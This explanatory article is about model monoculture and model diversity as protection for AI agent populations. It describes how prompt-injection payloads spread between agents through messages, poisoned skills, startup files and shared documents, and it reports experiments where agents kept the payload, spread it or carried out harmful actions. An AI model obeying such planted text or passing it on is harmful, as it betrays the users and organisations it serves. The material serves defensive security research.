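# Model monoculture and deliberate model diversity as protection for populations of AI agents

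## What a model monoculture is and how an attack spreads between agents

A model monoculture is a population of AI agents that all or mostly run the same language model or close relatives of it. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a field sown with a single variety. It reached AI through computer security, where one exploit can work on every machine that runs the same software. Model diversity is the deliberate use of different models in one population. Its supporters expect it to limit the damage when an attacker finds a text that takes over one agent, because the same text may fail on an agent that runs a different model. Whether diversity limits the damage depends on how attacks spread between agents and how much the supposedly different models have in common.

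### Agents and the routes between them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and messages, so that it can also take actions. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file. The surrounding software, called the agent framework, carries out the action and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

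An agent population is a set of agents that exchange messages or files, or share memory. Companies tend to acquire such agents piecemeal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes business units that automate their own work separately and then find that their agents have to coordinate. For example, an agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with one that grants computer access and one that sets up payroll.

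An attack can spread between agents most simply through direct messages. In the simulated coding teams in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents could message each other privately and read and write files in a shared workspace. An attack can also spread more slowly through memory. Agents save notes for later sessions, and when several agents share a memory store, text that one saves can reach the others.

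Other routes connect agents whose owners have never met. OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that people run on their own machines. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. Users can install "skills", packages that give an agent a new ability, from a marketplace called ClawHub, which automatically scans uploads for malware but does not require anyone to review the code. Moltbook is a forum where AI agents post and reply to one another.

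### Prompt injection

All of these routes deliver text, and text can carry a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in material an agent reads that the agent then obeys. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, in that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, slips malicious instructions into the conversation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the attack works because current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. A model receives its owner's orders, a colleague's message and a stranger's web page as one stream of text.

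Commercial products have had this weakness. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that let attackers hijack agents and steal customer records by putting malicious instructions in a sales-enquiry form, without any user having to click anything. Salesforce fixed the flaws before the security firm Zenity Labs made them public in September 2026.

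Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites an early benchmark that tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases. Attacks on an agent running GPT-4 succeeded about one time in four. Newer models resist attacks much better. According to OpenAI figures reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol is 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. Indirect injection, in which the hostile text is in outside content that the agent processes, is the kind that matters when agents read each other's output.

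An attack can spread through messages between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections succeeded 31% of the time when passed between agents and 43% of the time when they arrived in tool results. Four defences built into the software below the prompt level cut the overall success rate to 4.2% without changing the mix of models.

### One payload in an office of 100 agents

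A self-propagating payload is an injected text or file that takes over an agent and makes that agent pass it on to others. An office might have 100 agents, all running the same model. Five answer mail from outside, and the other 95 write code, pay invoices and keep the calendar.

1. **An agent reads the payload.** One of the five mail agents opens a stranger's message. The attacker cannot write to the other 95, so the payload has to travel to reach them. Papadopoulos and colleagues make the same point about real organisations, where few agents face outward and those deeper inside may hold greater powers.
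2. **The agent obeys it.** The model treats the stranger's text as an order. Most injected texts fail here, and a different model could produce a different outcome.
3. **The agent stores it where it will read it again.** A session's working context disappears when the session ends, and an infection that exists only there disappears too. A file can outlast it. OpenClaw loads an agent's configuration files at the start of every session, and Zhang and colleagues found no check on who had written them. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes documents that corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated task.
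4. **The agent passes it on.** The mail agent's reply, or a file it leaves in the shared folder, now contains the payload. An invoice agent opens the file, and the cycle starts again from the first step.

*Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes much the same course for an attack on OpenClaw, which moves from text in the prompt to a tool action, then to files that survive the session, and on to scheduled tasks and connected services. This scenario is plausible but is not a recorded incident. Recent evidence for the last step includes OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September 2026 that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had produced injections that made agents copy the hostile text into outgoing emails and files. Cross notes that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls, and that the published examples show a single agent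 copying the text, not a chain of agents. Academic groups have produced chains in test environments. Zhang and colleagues did so with a worm, and Papadopoulos and colleagues, who rate the danger as real but currently limited, did so with "mind viruses".

An outbreak needs all four steps, but the choice of model affects some more than others. The first step depends on who can write to whom, and the second depends mostly on the model. The third and fourth also require the model to comply, but the framework determines whether an agent may rewrite its own startup files or send mail unsupervised. Running different models is therefore mainly a bet that, at the second step, some agent along the chain will read the payload and continue its work without following it.

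### Monoculture collapse

Agents built on the same or similar models can fail together on the same inputs, whether or not anyone is deliberately attacking them. Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse" and illustrate it with a bank's fraud detection system. Five agents, all fine-tuned variants of one base model, monitor transactions, analyse patterns, score risk, check compliance and raise alerts. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The losses continue until human auditors spot the pattern.

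The case is invented, and *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer from Gradient Institute, describes the idea as largely theoretical at the time of the guide. Even so, someone watching the outputs cannot tell five agents making the same mistake from five agents confirming a correct answer. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents persuade each other of an error. Agents in a monoculture can make the same mistake without communicating, because the model already had the weakness when somebody chose it.

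An attack's average success rate doesn't show whether agents fail together. Suppose a model resists 97 of every 100 injected texts. If each agent fails independently, a text sent to all 100 agents in the office takes over about three of them. If instead three of every 100 texts work on every copy of the model and the other 97 work on none, the average is still three agents per text, but 97 texts do nothing and three take over all 100 agents. Real populations fall somewhere between these cases, because models choose their words partly at random and agents have different instructions. An attacker who can buy access to the same model can make a takeover of the whole office more likely by testing texts in private and sending only one that works.

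Organisations can test for shared blind spots before these cause harm. Reid and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same unfamiliar cases and comparing the answers. If agents that occasionally disagree about familiar kinds of fraud all make the same confident errors on new kinds, this suggests a shared blind spot. The comparison can overstate diversity, because two agents may express the same idea in different words.

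According to Reid and colleagues, a single shared base model is nonetheless the status quo, because making agents differ takes resources and makes the system harder to maintain and less predictable.

### Levels at which agents can differ

"The same" and "different" are matters of degree. Two agents can differ in any of the following respects and match in all the others.

| Level | What varies | What may still be shared |
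|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Role, task, warnings about attacks | The model and its blind spots |
| Model version | Release, size or fine-tuning | Base model and much of the training data |
| Model family | The line of models, with its own base model and training | The company that serves it; public training data |
| Provider | The company that runs the model and sells access | Data and training methods; sometimes the very same model |
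| Agent framework | Handling of memory, tools, files and messages | The model inside it; the skill marketplace |
| Host | The computer or cloud account | Everything above |

The bank's five agents are diverse in the first row, where each has a separate job, and nearly uniform in the second. Differences in instructions can still help. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning made agents almost completely immune to the mind viruses in their study. However, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that guardrails written into the instructions failed, and attributes this to their being in the same layer that attackers manipulate.

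Uniformity is harder to see in the lower rows of the table. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used outputs from its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama, which come from two other companies. This practice is called distillation. An office running R1 and those versions of Qwen and Llama would list three models, two of them trained on the outputs of the third. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates a pool of models by how differently they fail under attack, regardless of how differently developers built them. Its score is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models in the pool. For a pool of 20 models and a target of 17, the score is 0.1 if two attacks are enough and 0.85 if each of the 17 needs its own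 attack.

The framework can also undo diversity among models. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenClaw with five different models, and each time the software loaded the same startup files with the same trust. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model up to governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Chu's argument is about detection, which model diversity does not provide by itself, but diversity has a similar limit because changing the model does not repair a marketplace that distributes a poisoned skill.

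### Two benefits and an objection

People usually recommend model diversity for one of two reasons. The first is containment, since a payload that takes over agents on one model may fail on neighbouring agents that run another, which slows or stops the outbreak. The second is error-catching, since an agent on a different model may notice a mistake that a copy of the first model would accept. *PlanFlip* (2026) argues for the second on security grounds. Its attack corrupts the plan that a group of agents follows, and also biases the critic agent that checks the plan when the critic runs the same model. The paper calls different underlying models a "security prerequisite".

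Model diversity can provide one of these benefits without the other. To contain an attack, the neighbouring agent only has to ignore the payload, and the infected agent may keep running undetected. To catch an error, the second agent must recognise the fault and report it. A reviewer on a different model might correct another agent's arithmetic and still follow the same injected instructions. Containment calls for different models along the paths that messages take, while error-catching calls for a reviewer that runs on a different model from the agent it checks.

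There is a serious case for running one well-defended model everywhere instead of a mixture. The best defences have improved quickly. OpenAI says that training against GPT-Red's attacks cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures sixfold on the company's hardest benchmark of direct injection. Agent products, meanwhile, vary widely in how well they resist attack. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) measured overall attack success at 16% for the most resistant of six products and 55% for the least. An office split evenly between those two would face an average rate of about 35%, more than double the rate for the better product alone. If every agent can open the shared folder, an attacker needs to compromise only one of the weaker agents to reach it. The six products differ in their software as well as their models, so the spread can't be attributed to models alone, but it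 does show that a careless mixture can be much less secure than its best product.

The single-model office is safer on an average day, but the rare text that beats its strong model may then work on every agent in the building. Whether a mixture would help on that day depends on whether a text that defeats the strongest model usually defeats the weaker ones too. Part of a mixed office keeps running if texts tend to work on one model and fail on others. Otherwise, adding weaker models protects nobody and gives the attacker more ways in.

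## What crop mixtures and the Windows debate showed

Many plant diseases attack some varieties of a crop but not others, so farming offers the best evidence that a mixture can slow an outbreak. Computer networks are more like agent populations, but the case for diversity in them rests more on argument than on trials.

### The maize blight of 1970

Companies make hybrid maize seed by crossing two parent lines, and they have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels by hand. Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made that labour unnecessary. It is genetic material outside the cell nucleus that keeps a plant from producing fertile pollen. According to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*, breeders put this cytoplasm into more and more of their best lines during the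 1960s. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of American maize carried it.

The same cytoplasm made plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease. Bruns (2017) recounts in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* that scientists found the strain in the Philippines in 1961 and that it reached the Corn Belt in 1969. The 1970 epidemic destroyed 15% of the crop, at a cost of $1 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at 16%, or about $8 billion in today's money. Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, said in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known about the susceptibility.

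Farmers were growing many different hybrids, so a list of varieties would have looked diverse, but the hybrids had a weakness in a component they shared. Although almost the entire crop was susceptible, it lost only about a sixth of its yield, because the fungus still had to reach the plants in conditions where it could thrive. *Blight is right* (2012) rules out bad weather as the cause of the 1970 loss but notes that some other years brought larger losses.

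The epidemic lasted only one year because growers could go back to seed stocks without the Texas cytoplasm, according to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*. Those stocks performed less well, and workers had to detassel them by hand.

### Mixed rice in Yunnan

The best-known trial of deliberate mixing took place in Yunnan, in south-west China. A fungal disease called blast seriously damages glutinous (sticky) rice there but harms the widely grown hybrid rice much less. Zhu Youyong and colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2000 and described the work in more detail in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001).

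In their first attempt, in 1997, they planted a different variety in each of several adjacent fields of about 0.067 hectares, and blast was severe wherever the variety was susceptible. Farmers elsewhere in the county drew on a practice of their own to change the design. They planted one row of glutinous rice between every four rows of hybrid rice in the same field, and blast fell sharply.

In 1998 the researchers extended this pattern to all the rice fields of five townships, 812 hectares, and in 1999 to 3,342 hectares in ten townships. At 15 sites in the first year and 30 in the second, they divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture and one with each variety alone. They then measured the share of grain-head branches that the fungus had killed.

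In 1998 the glutinous rice had 94 to 99% less blast in mixed fields than when grown alone. The hybrids had 1 to 25% less that year and 59% less on average in 1999, when farmers needed no fungicide against blast. Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the trial, reported that the glutinous variety's yield rose 89%. Mixed fields produced 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than fields of only hybrid rice. Some of that gain came from planting more rice, because farmers added glutinous rows without removing any hybrid rows.

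The 94% figure makes the trial look like stronger evidence for adding vulnerable models to a strong population than it is. About four-fifths of the rows held a resistant variety, and a farmer who cared only about blast could have planted only resistant varieties. The mixture let farmers grow a valuable but susceptible crop without losing it to disease. The improvement in the resistant hybrids is more surprising, since the farmers had added susceptible plants next to them. Zhu and colleagues were still testing explanations when they wrote the chapter.

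### Why mixtures work and where they fail

Mixtures probably slow disease mainly by putting more distance between susceptible plants. Many spores land close to the plant that released them, and in a mixture the nearest plants often belong to a variety that the fungus cannot infect. The plant pathologist C. C. Mundt, writing in Mew and colleagues' volume, reports that in simple mixtures the infection rate falls with the logarithm of the susceptible share. Resistant plants also act as a physical barrier. In the same volume, S. Koizumi reviews Japanese experience and finds that they interrupt the spread of blast both along the ground and up through the leaves, from where it reaches the grain.

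Some plants also become harder to infect after contact with a strain that cannot infect them. This effect, called induced resistance, loosely resembles vaccination. Koizumi considers it less important than the other two mechanisms. Against leaf blast, it protects only the leaves the harmless strain has touched.

Mixtures seem to control disease better over large areas than in small plots. Mundt cites East Germany, where the share of barley area planted with mixtures rose from nothing in 1980 to 92% in 1990 while the severity of mildew fell from 50% to 10%. These are two trends in one country, so we can't tell how much of the fall the mixtures caused. In Koizumi's tally of Japanese rice trials, most of them in small plots under heavy infection, mixtures cut leaf blast by 52% on average and blast in the grain heads by 26%. A few mixtures had more disease than the average of their components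 grown separately. Mixtures of ten components cut leaf blast by 74%, compared with 48% for mixtures of two.

The more serious limit is that pathogens adapt. In 1995 farmers in Miyagi, in northern Japan, began growing a mixture of three lines of the rice variety Sasanishiki, each with a different gene for resistance to blast, a fungal disease. In 1996 researchers found a race of the fungus that could attack all three. Breeders added a fourth line in 1997, and a race that could attack that line appeared in 1998. Damage stayed small, which Koizumi attributes to the rarity of these races, weather that did not favour the fungus and one fungicide spray.

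Mundt is less worried, because limited field observations elsewhere have not detected rapid selection for pathogen races that overcome several varieties. He adds that neither models nor experiments have settled the question. In Koizumi's experimental plots, races able to attack both lines of a two-line mixture were dominant by the second crop, but no race able to attack all ten components appeared in the ten-component mixture.

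### The case against the Windows monoculture

In September 2003, seven security specialists applied the farming argument to computers in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They noted that power, banking and air traffic control all run on networked computers, and reasoned that an attack can threaten a whole society in only two ways. It can hit a system that is unique and indispensable, or it can spread from machine to machine on its own, which they called cascade failure. A government can protect a unique system with guards and money. Cascades are harder to stop because they spread among ordinary computers whose owners have no training in security.

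A worm, a program that copies itself across a network, spreads fastest when most of the machines it reaches run the software it was written to attack. Geer and colleagues cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so a worm written for Windows would nearly always reach another Windows machine. A backup machine protects against random faults, because two machines rarely break at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against a worm if it has the same security hole. Geer and colleagues concluded that only machines of different kinds protect against a cascade of failures.

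The rest of their case concerned Microsoft. They argued that the company tied its programs together so tightly that customers could not leave, and that the resulting complexity caused security flaws. The weakest step is their claim that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing systems. They based it on estimates that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code and a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code size, not on a count of flaws. They did not expect the market to correct itself, because customers were locked in. They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer its Office programs on other systems, and to limit any one operating system to half of the machines in a critical industry.

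Two of Geer and colleagues' own examples complicate their argument. The Nimda worm could spread through any of five vulnerabilities, and an attacker who can combine five Windows flaws can also combine flaws from two operating systems. The Slammer worm used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, so prompt updating would have stopped it without diversity. Geer and colleagues answered that patches were arriving every six days and regularly introduced new flaws, so few users could keep up.

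The trade group that published the report had already campaigned against Microsoft in competition cases, and the argument soon became political. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) reports that Geer's employer, a security company, fired him the day after the release.

### Replies to the 2003 report

In an exchange with Geer printed as *Monoculture*, Dave Aucsmith objected that diversity costs money and that companies buy computers to get work done. He pointed out that an airline doesn't fly as many types of aircraft as possible in case one type has a design defect. Bradner (2004) accepted the principle of diversity but doubted that enough different systems existed. An organisation that ran ten operating systems with no shared code would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but Bradner could not think of more than three possible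 systems.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven original authors, later raised his own objections in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that two computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought that one system run by experts was safer than two run by people with less expertise. In his view, two systems are little better than one, and a second system adds security holes because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part.

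The Storm figures are evidence against the idea that a shared flaw brings down every machine, though 10 million infections is still a large outbreak. They do not show that diversity is useless, because the firewalls and antivirus programs on Schneier's list are diverse, in layers other than the operating system.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, gave the most useful reply, because they separated the attacks that a monoculture makes worse from those it does not. (Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, is a different person from Bruce Schneier.) The argument came out of a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks on desktop computers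 into three classes. The last column below extends these classes to agents.

| Attack class | What the attacker exploits | Effect of a monoculture | Nearest equivalent among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up the machine | Helps, because experts can lock down one setup | An agent with permissions it doesn't need |
| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Hurts, because one flaw works everywhere | A text that the model wrongly obeys |
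| Trust | A machine's assumption that another machine is honest | Helps, because a diverse network has more kinds of weak machine to enter through | An agent that acts on a colleague's message without checking it |

Diversity therefore improves security only where technology attacks are the main danger. The workshop participants believed that configuration mistakes were the larger problem in 2007, although they had no data on how common each kind of problem was. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture and to redesign its networks so that machines trusted each other less. They expected attackers to turn to technology flaws once easier attacks stopped working.

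A self-propagating payload belongs to two of these classes. It needs a model that obeys text it should ignore and agents that treat messages from fellow agents as safe. Running different models reduces the first problem but can make the second worse.

### Varying each copy of the same software

Automated diversity offered the Air Force an alternative to choosing between one vendor and several. It makes small random changes to the internal details of each copy of a program without changing what the program does. The best-known form is randomised memory layout, which Microsoft built into Windows Vista. Many attacks work by sending a program to a particular address in memory. If each computer arranges its memory differently, the address is usually wrong and the program crashes before the attacker gains control. According to the workshop report, such an attack typically stops after two to four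 instructions.

Diversity makes an attacker do more work for each target. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019) describes an attacker who can no longer rely on a generic flaw and has to plant a specific variant in advance or steal existing variants to study them. Randomisation, however, works only with some probability. When it does work, the attack crashes the program instead of taking it over, which helps little where the system has to stay up. Data left behind by a crash can also reveal the program's secret randomised arrangement.

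*N-Variant Systems* describes a defense that does not rely on secrets. It runs variants of one program, built so that, for large classes of attack, no single input can compromise all of them. This differs from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program independently in the hope that their mistakes will differ. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, uses uniformity instead. Many identical copies of a program watch for attacks and alert the others when they detect one.

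Randomised memory layout has no close counterpart for language models. It works because a memory attack depends on accidental details that the designer can change freely. A prompt injection depends on what the text means, and the model has to interpret meaning to do its job. Prompt injection therefore fits the 2008 workshop report's warning that automated diversity could not stop attacks that exploit the intended behaviour of an interface. The closest easy substitute is to reword each agent's instructions. This may stop an attack that depends on exact wording, but every copy of the model still has the same weaknesses.

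### A monoculture failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines halted services, and TechTarget reports disruption at healthcare organisations and government agencies.

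CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to two mismatched parts of its software, one that expected 21 inputs and one that supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no problems for months because every earlier update, like the company's tests, accepted any value for the twenty-first input. The July update was the first to check that value, which made Falcon try to read memory past the end of its input list. Because Falcon runs at the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) adds that an attacker could not have exploited the bug.

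Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. A company with a mixture of operating systems would have kept some of its computers running, as Geer and colleagues had argued. Market share would have given little warning of the harm, because the affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines but belonged to organisations that run critical services. A similar concentration could arise among agents if one model ran in few offices but in most hospitals.

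CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to wider ones, and lets customers control when they receive them. These were its main remedies, and neither involved a second vendor. Staging means that different machines run different versions for a while, so a fault shows up before it reaches them all. Customers of a hosted language model face the same kind of risk if the provider changes the model for all of them at once, and staged releases would help there too. They help less against an attacker, who can wait until the new version is everywhere.

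### From fields and desktops to agents

The lesson about placement applies best to AI agents. In Yunnan, planting different rice varieties in rows within a field worked, but alternating varieties from field to field did not. An office that gives its sales agents one model and its finance agents another resembles the failed design, since a payload that gets into a department can still spread to every agent there. The maize blight is also relevant, because models with different names can share a hidden weakness, as the maize hybrids did. Its aftermath suggests that an organisation can benefit from having a second model ready to switch to, even if it normally runs only one.

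The mechanisms that protect a mixed field carry over less well to AI agents. An infected plant releases a limited number of spores and cannot aim them, so each one that lands on a resistant neighbour is lost. An infected agent can send the same message to every colleague with almost no effort, and failed copies do not reduce the number that succeed. A resistant agent forms a barrier only if messages have to pass through it, as they do in a chain of agents but not in a shared folder that everyone can open. Induced resistance has no natural counterpart, because an agent that ignores a payload does not usually become better at ignoring the next one. The closest equivalent is the warnings in Locasto and colleagues' design, which someone has to build.

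The largest difference is the adversary. A fungus meets a new variety by chance and needs a mutation to overcome it, which is why the race that ruined the 1970 crop took eight years to reach the Corn Belt after its discovery in the Philippines. Even the quick adaptation in Miyagi took a growing season or more each time. A human attacker can privately test texts against every model an office is likely to use, then send one text that works on several of them or a separate text for each, much as Nimda had five ways of infecting machines. Field trials measure how well a mixture does against a disease that wasn't designed to defeat it, so their figures are likely to be too optimistic for agents that face a determined attacker. The figures are a better guide to payloads that spread without a plan, such as a text written for one popular model that happens to reach agents running on others.

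## What outbreak experiments found, model by model

Researchers have released self-propagating payloads into test populations of AI agents to see how far they spread. The spread depended heavily on which model the agents ran and on the route the payload took. In almost every test, all the agents ran the same model, so the results mostly compare monocultures and are only indirect evidence about mixed populations.

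### How often an infected agent takes over a clean one

Zhang and colleagues tested a worm on OpenClaw agents in a closed network, using five models in turn. An infected agent tried to pass the worm to a clean one by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a poisoned skill package or asking directly. The worm carried one of three harmful actions: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources or fetching further orders from the attacker. They ran 50 trials for each combination of model, route and action, or 2,250 in total. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each lasting up to eight conversational turns.

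A trial counted as a success only if the clean agent saved the payload in its startup instructions, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and passed the payload on during an unrelated conversation.

| Model | Web page | Poisoned skill | Direct request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
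| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| Mean of the five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Moving from the weakest model to the strongest halved the attacks' overall success rate, but the benefit depended on how the attack arrived. Replacing Minimax-M2.5 with GLM-5 would make an office much safer from hostile messages but no safer from a poisoned skill. Only Kimi-K2.5 resisted poisoned skills to any real degree.

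The worm used fixed templates that were not tailored to each model, but it still succeeded at least 31% of the time by every route on every model. None of the five models was resistant enough to protect a mixed population the way the resistant hybrid rice did in Yunnan.

Repeated attempts also let the worm take over some agents that had resisted the first one. It took over DeepSeek-V3.2 agents 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% of the time after up to three attempts. For GLM-5, the rate rose only from 48% to 56%.

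Some agents passed the worm on without carrying out its harmful action. Of the agents running Kimi-K2.5, 65% saved the payload and 55% passed it on, but only 48% executed it, because the model often refused the suspicious command after the restart. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". A company that looked only for harmful actions would count them as healthy, even though they can spread the worm to clean agents.

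### Resistance depends on the payload as well as the model

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied payloads that spread by persuasion. In their "virus chain", an infected agent and a clean one exchanged messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped the conversation and left only the agents' files. Agents whose files now contained the payload and instructions to spread it then met new clean agents. The four payloads called for actions that ranged in severity from writing an advertisement into a text file to deleting a user's files.

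Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put a payload in its own startup file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its startup file gave it no identity or instructions. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, so general capability did not predict resistance.

The ranking changed in simulated coding teams of six agents, where one agent started out infected with a belief and could only send messages. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign beliefs spread on every model, including Sonnet 4.6, although agents on DeepSeek V3.2 did not write a belief in AI welfare into their memory files, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited capability. Because a model such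 as GPT-5.4 resisted one kind of belief but not another, a company that adds a "resistant" model to its mixture has to check which beliefs that model resists.

These comparisons are biased because the researchers developed their payloads against Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, then tried them on other models. Some of the other models may have resisted only because no payload was tuned to them. The evidence for real resistance is strongest for Sonnet 4.6, since the researchers tried to develop payloads specifically for it and failed, even when the action was harmless.

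A good score against direct attacks is not enough to show that a model will resist malicious instructions from other agents either. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) tested teams of robots controlled by language models. GPT-5.1 had a perfect score of 100 for security against malicious prompts, yet it scored 0.62 for infectiousness once malicious instructions were spreading through messages between robots. GPT-4o scored 91.2 for security and 0.76 for infectiousness.

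### How far payloads travel

To spread, a payload has to survive each hand-off and get the next agent to follow it. Zhang and colleagues followed 90 chains of up to five hops, using Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of their five models. Chains that spread through poisoned skills lasted 4.8 hops on average, and those that spread through web pages lasted 4.1. Skill packages and web pages deliver the same words every time, but chains that relied on agents repeating the instructions lasted only 3.0 hops, because each agent reworded the text and it gradually sounded less authoritative.

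Rewording can also change what a payload is about. In the virus chain, some of the beliefs that Papadopoulos and colleagues released kept spreading for ten hops but lost their original content. One payload that promoted American dominance became advice about the stability of the machine's own software. The researchers expect content to survive less well in a more varied pool of agents, which is a modest argument for diversity, but they did not test this.

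The infection rate also depended on where the agent stored the payload. Agents that saved it in their startup file infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that saved it in another file, mostly because they never tried to pass it on.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person had a private assistant, and the assistants never contacted one another directly. People exchanged reports, code and other files, and asked their assistants to read them or write new ones. A payload in one file could enter an assistant's memory, and the assistant could then reproduce it in the next file it wrote. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 assistants, and ran each simulation twice on each of four models. All the assistants in a population used the same model and ran on OpenClaw.

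| Model | Assistants infected | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Chance of infection on reading an infected file | Estimated chance that a chain continues at each hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% | 98% |

An assistant counted as infected if its memory held the attacker's goal. Fewer also kept enough of the instructions to spread it (32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

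The models differed less in how often they became infected after reading an infected file than in the final size of the outbreak. Much of the difference in outbreak size came from how often infected assistants copied the payload into new files. Those on GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often as the average, so clean assistants encountered infected files less often. An agent that is easy to infect can therefore still slow an outbreak if it rarely passes the payload on.

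Each of the four rows in the table reports a different attack, because the researchers developed a separate payload for each model. The payload for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of cost, when about a fifth of test outbreaks were reaching a second hop. The figures show what an attacker can achieve against a known monoculture, but not whether the payload built for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. The main experiments also let assistants send files to an outside service that the attacker ran, an advantage that strict limits on outgoing connections would remove.

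### Images that spread between agents

A payload can also be an image. In 2024 Gu and colleagues described Agent Smith, an attack in which an altered image spreads among agents that can process pictures. Ma, Yang and Zhang repeated the attack on 128 agents in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026). In each of 64 rounds, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and discussed it with the other, which then stored a copy. Four agents were infected at the start, and the image had typically reached more than half of the population by round 8 and 95% by about round 13.

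Ma and colleagues describe the early growth with a simple equation. If a share *p* of agents carries the image, the share in the next round is

*p* + ½ *a p*(1 − *p*) − *r p*,

where *a* is the chance that a clean agent catches the infection from an infected partner and *r* is the chance that an infected agent recovers in that round. The factor of one half is there because only one agent in each pair passes on a picture. While *p* is small, the infection grows if *a* is more than twice *r*.

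All 128 agents ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Ma and colleagues note that sharing a model makes the population more vulnerable, and they treat this as a harder test for their defence. They did not compare this population with a mixed one. The agents also shared the component that retrieves pictures from the album, and the attack image spread largely because it was easy to retrieve. Agents with different language models but the same retrieval component might therefore still spread the image.

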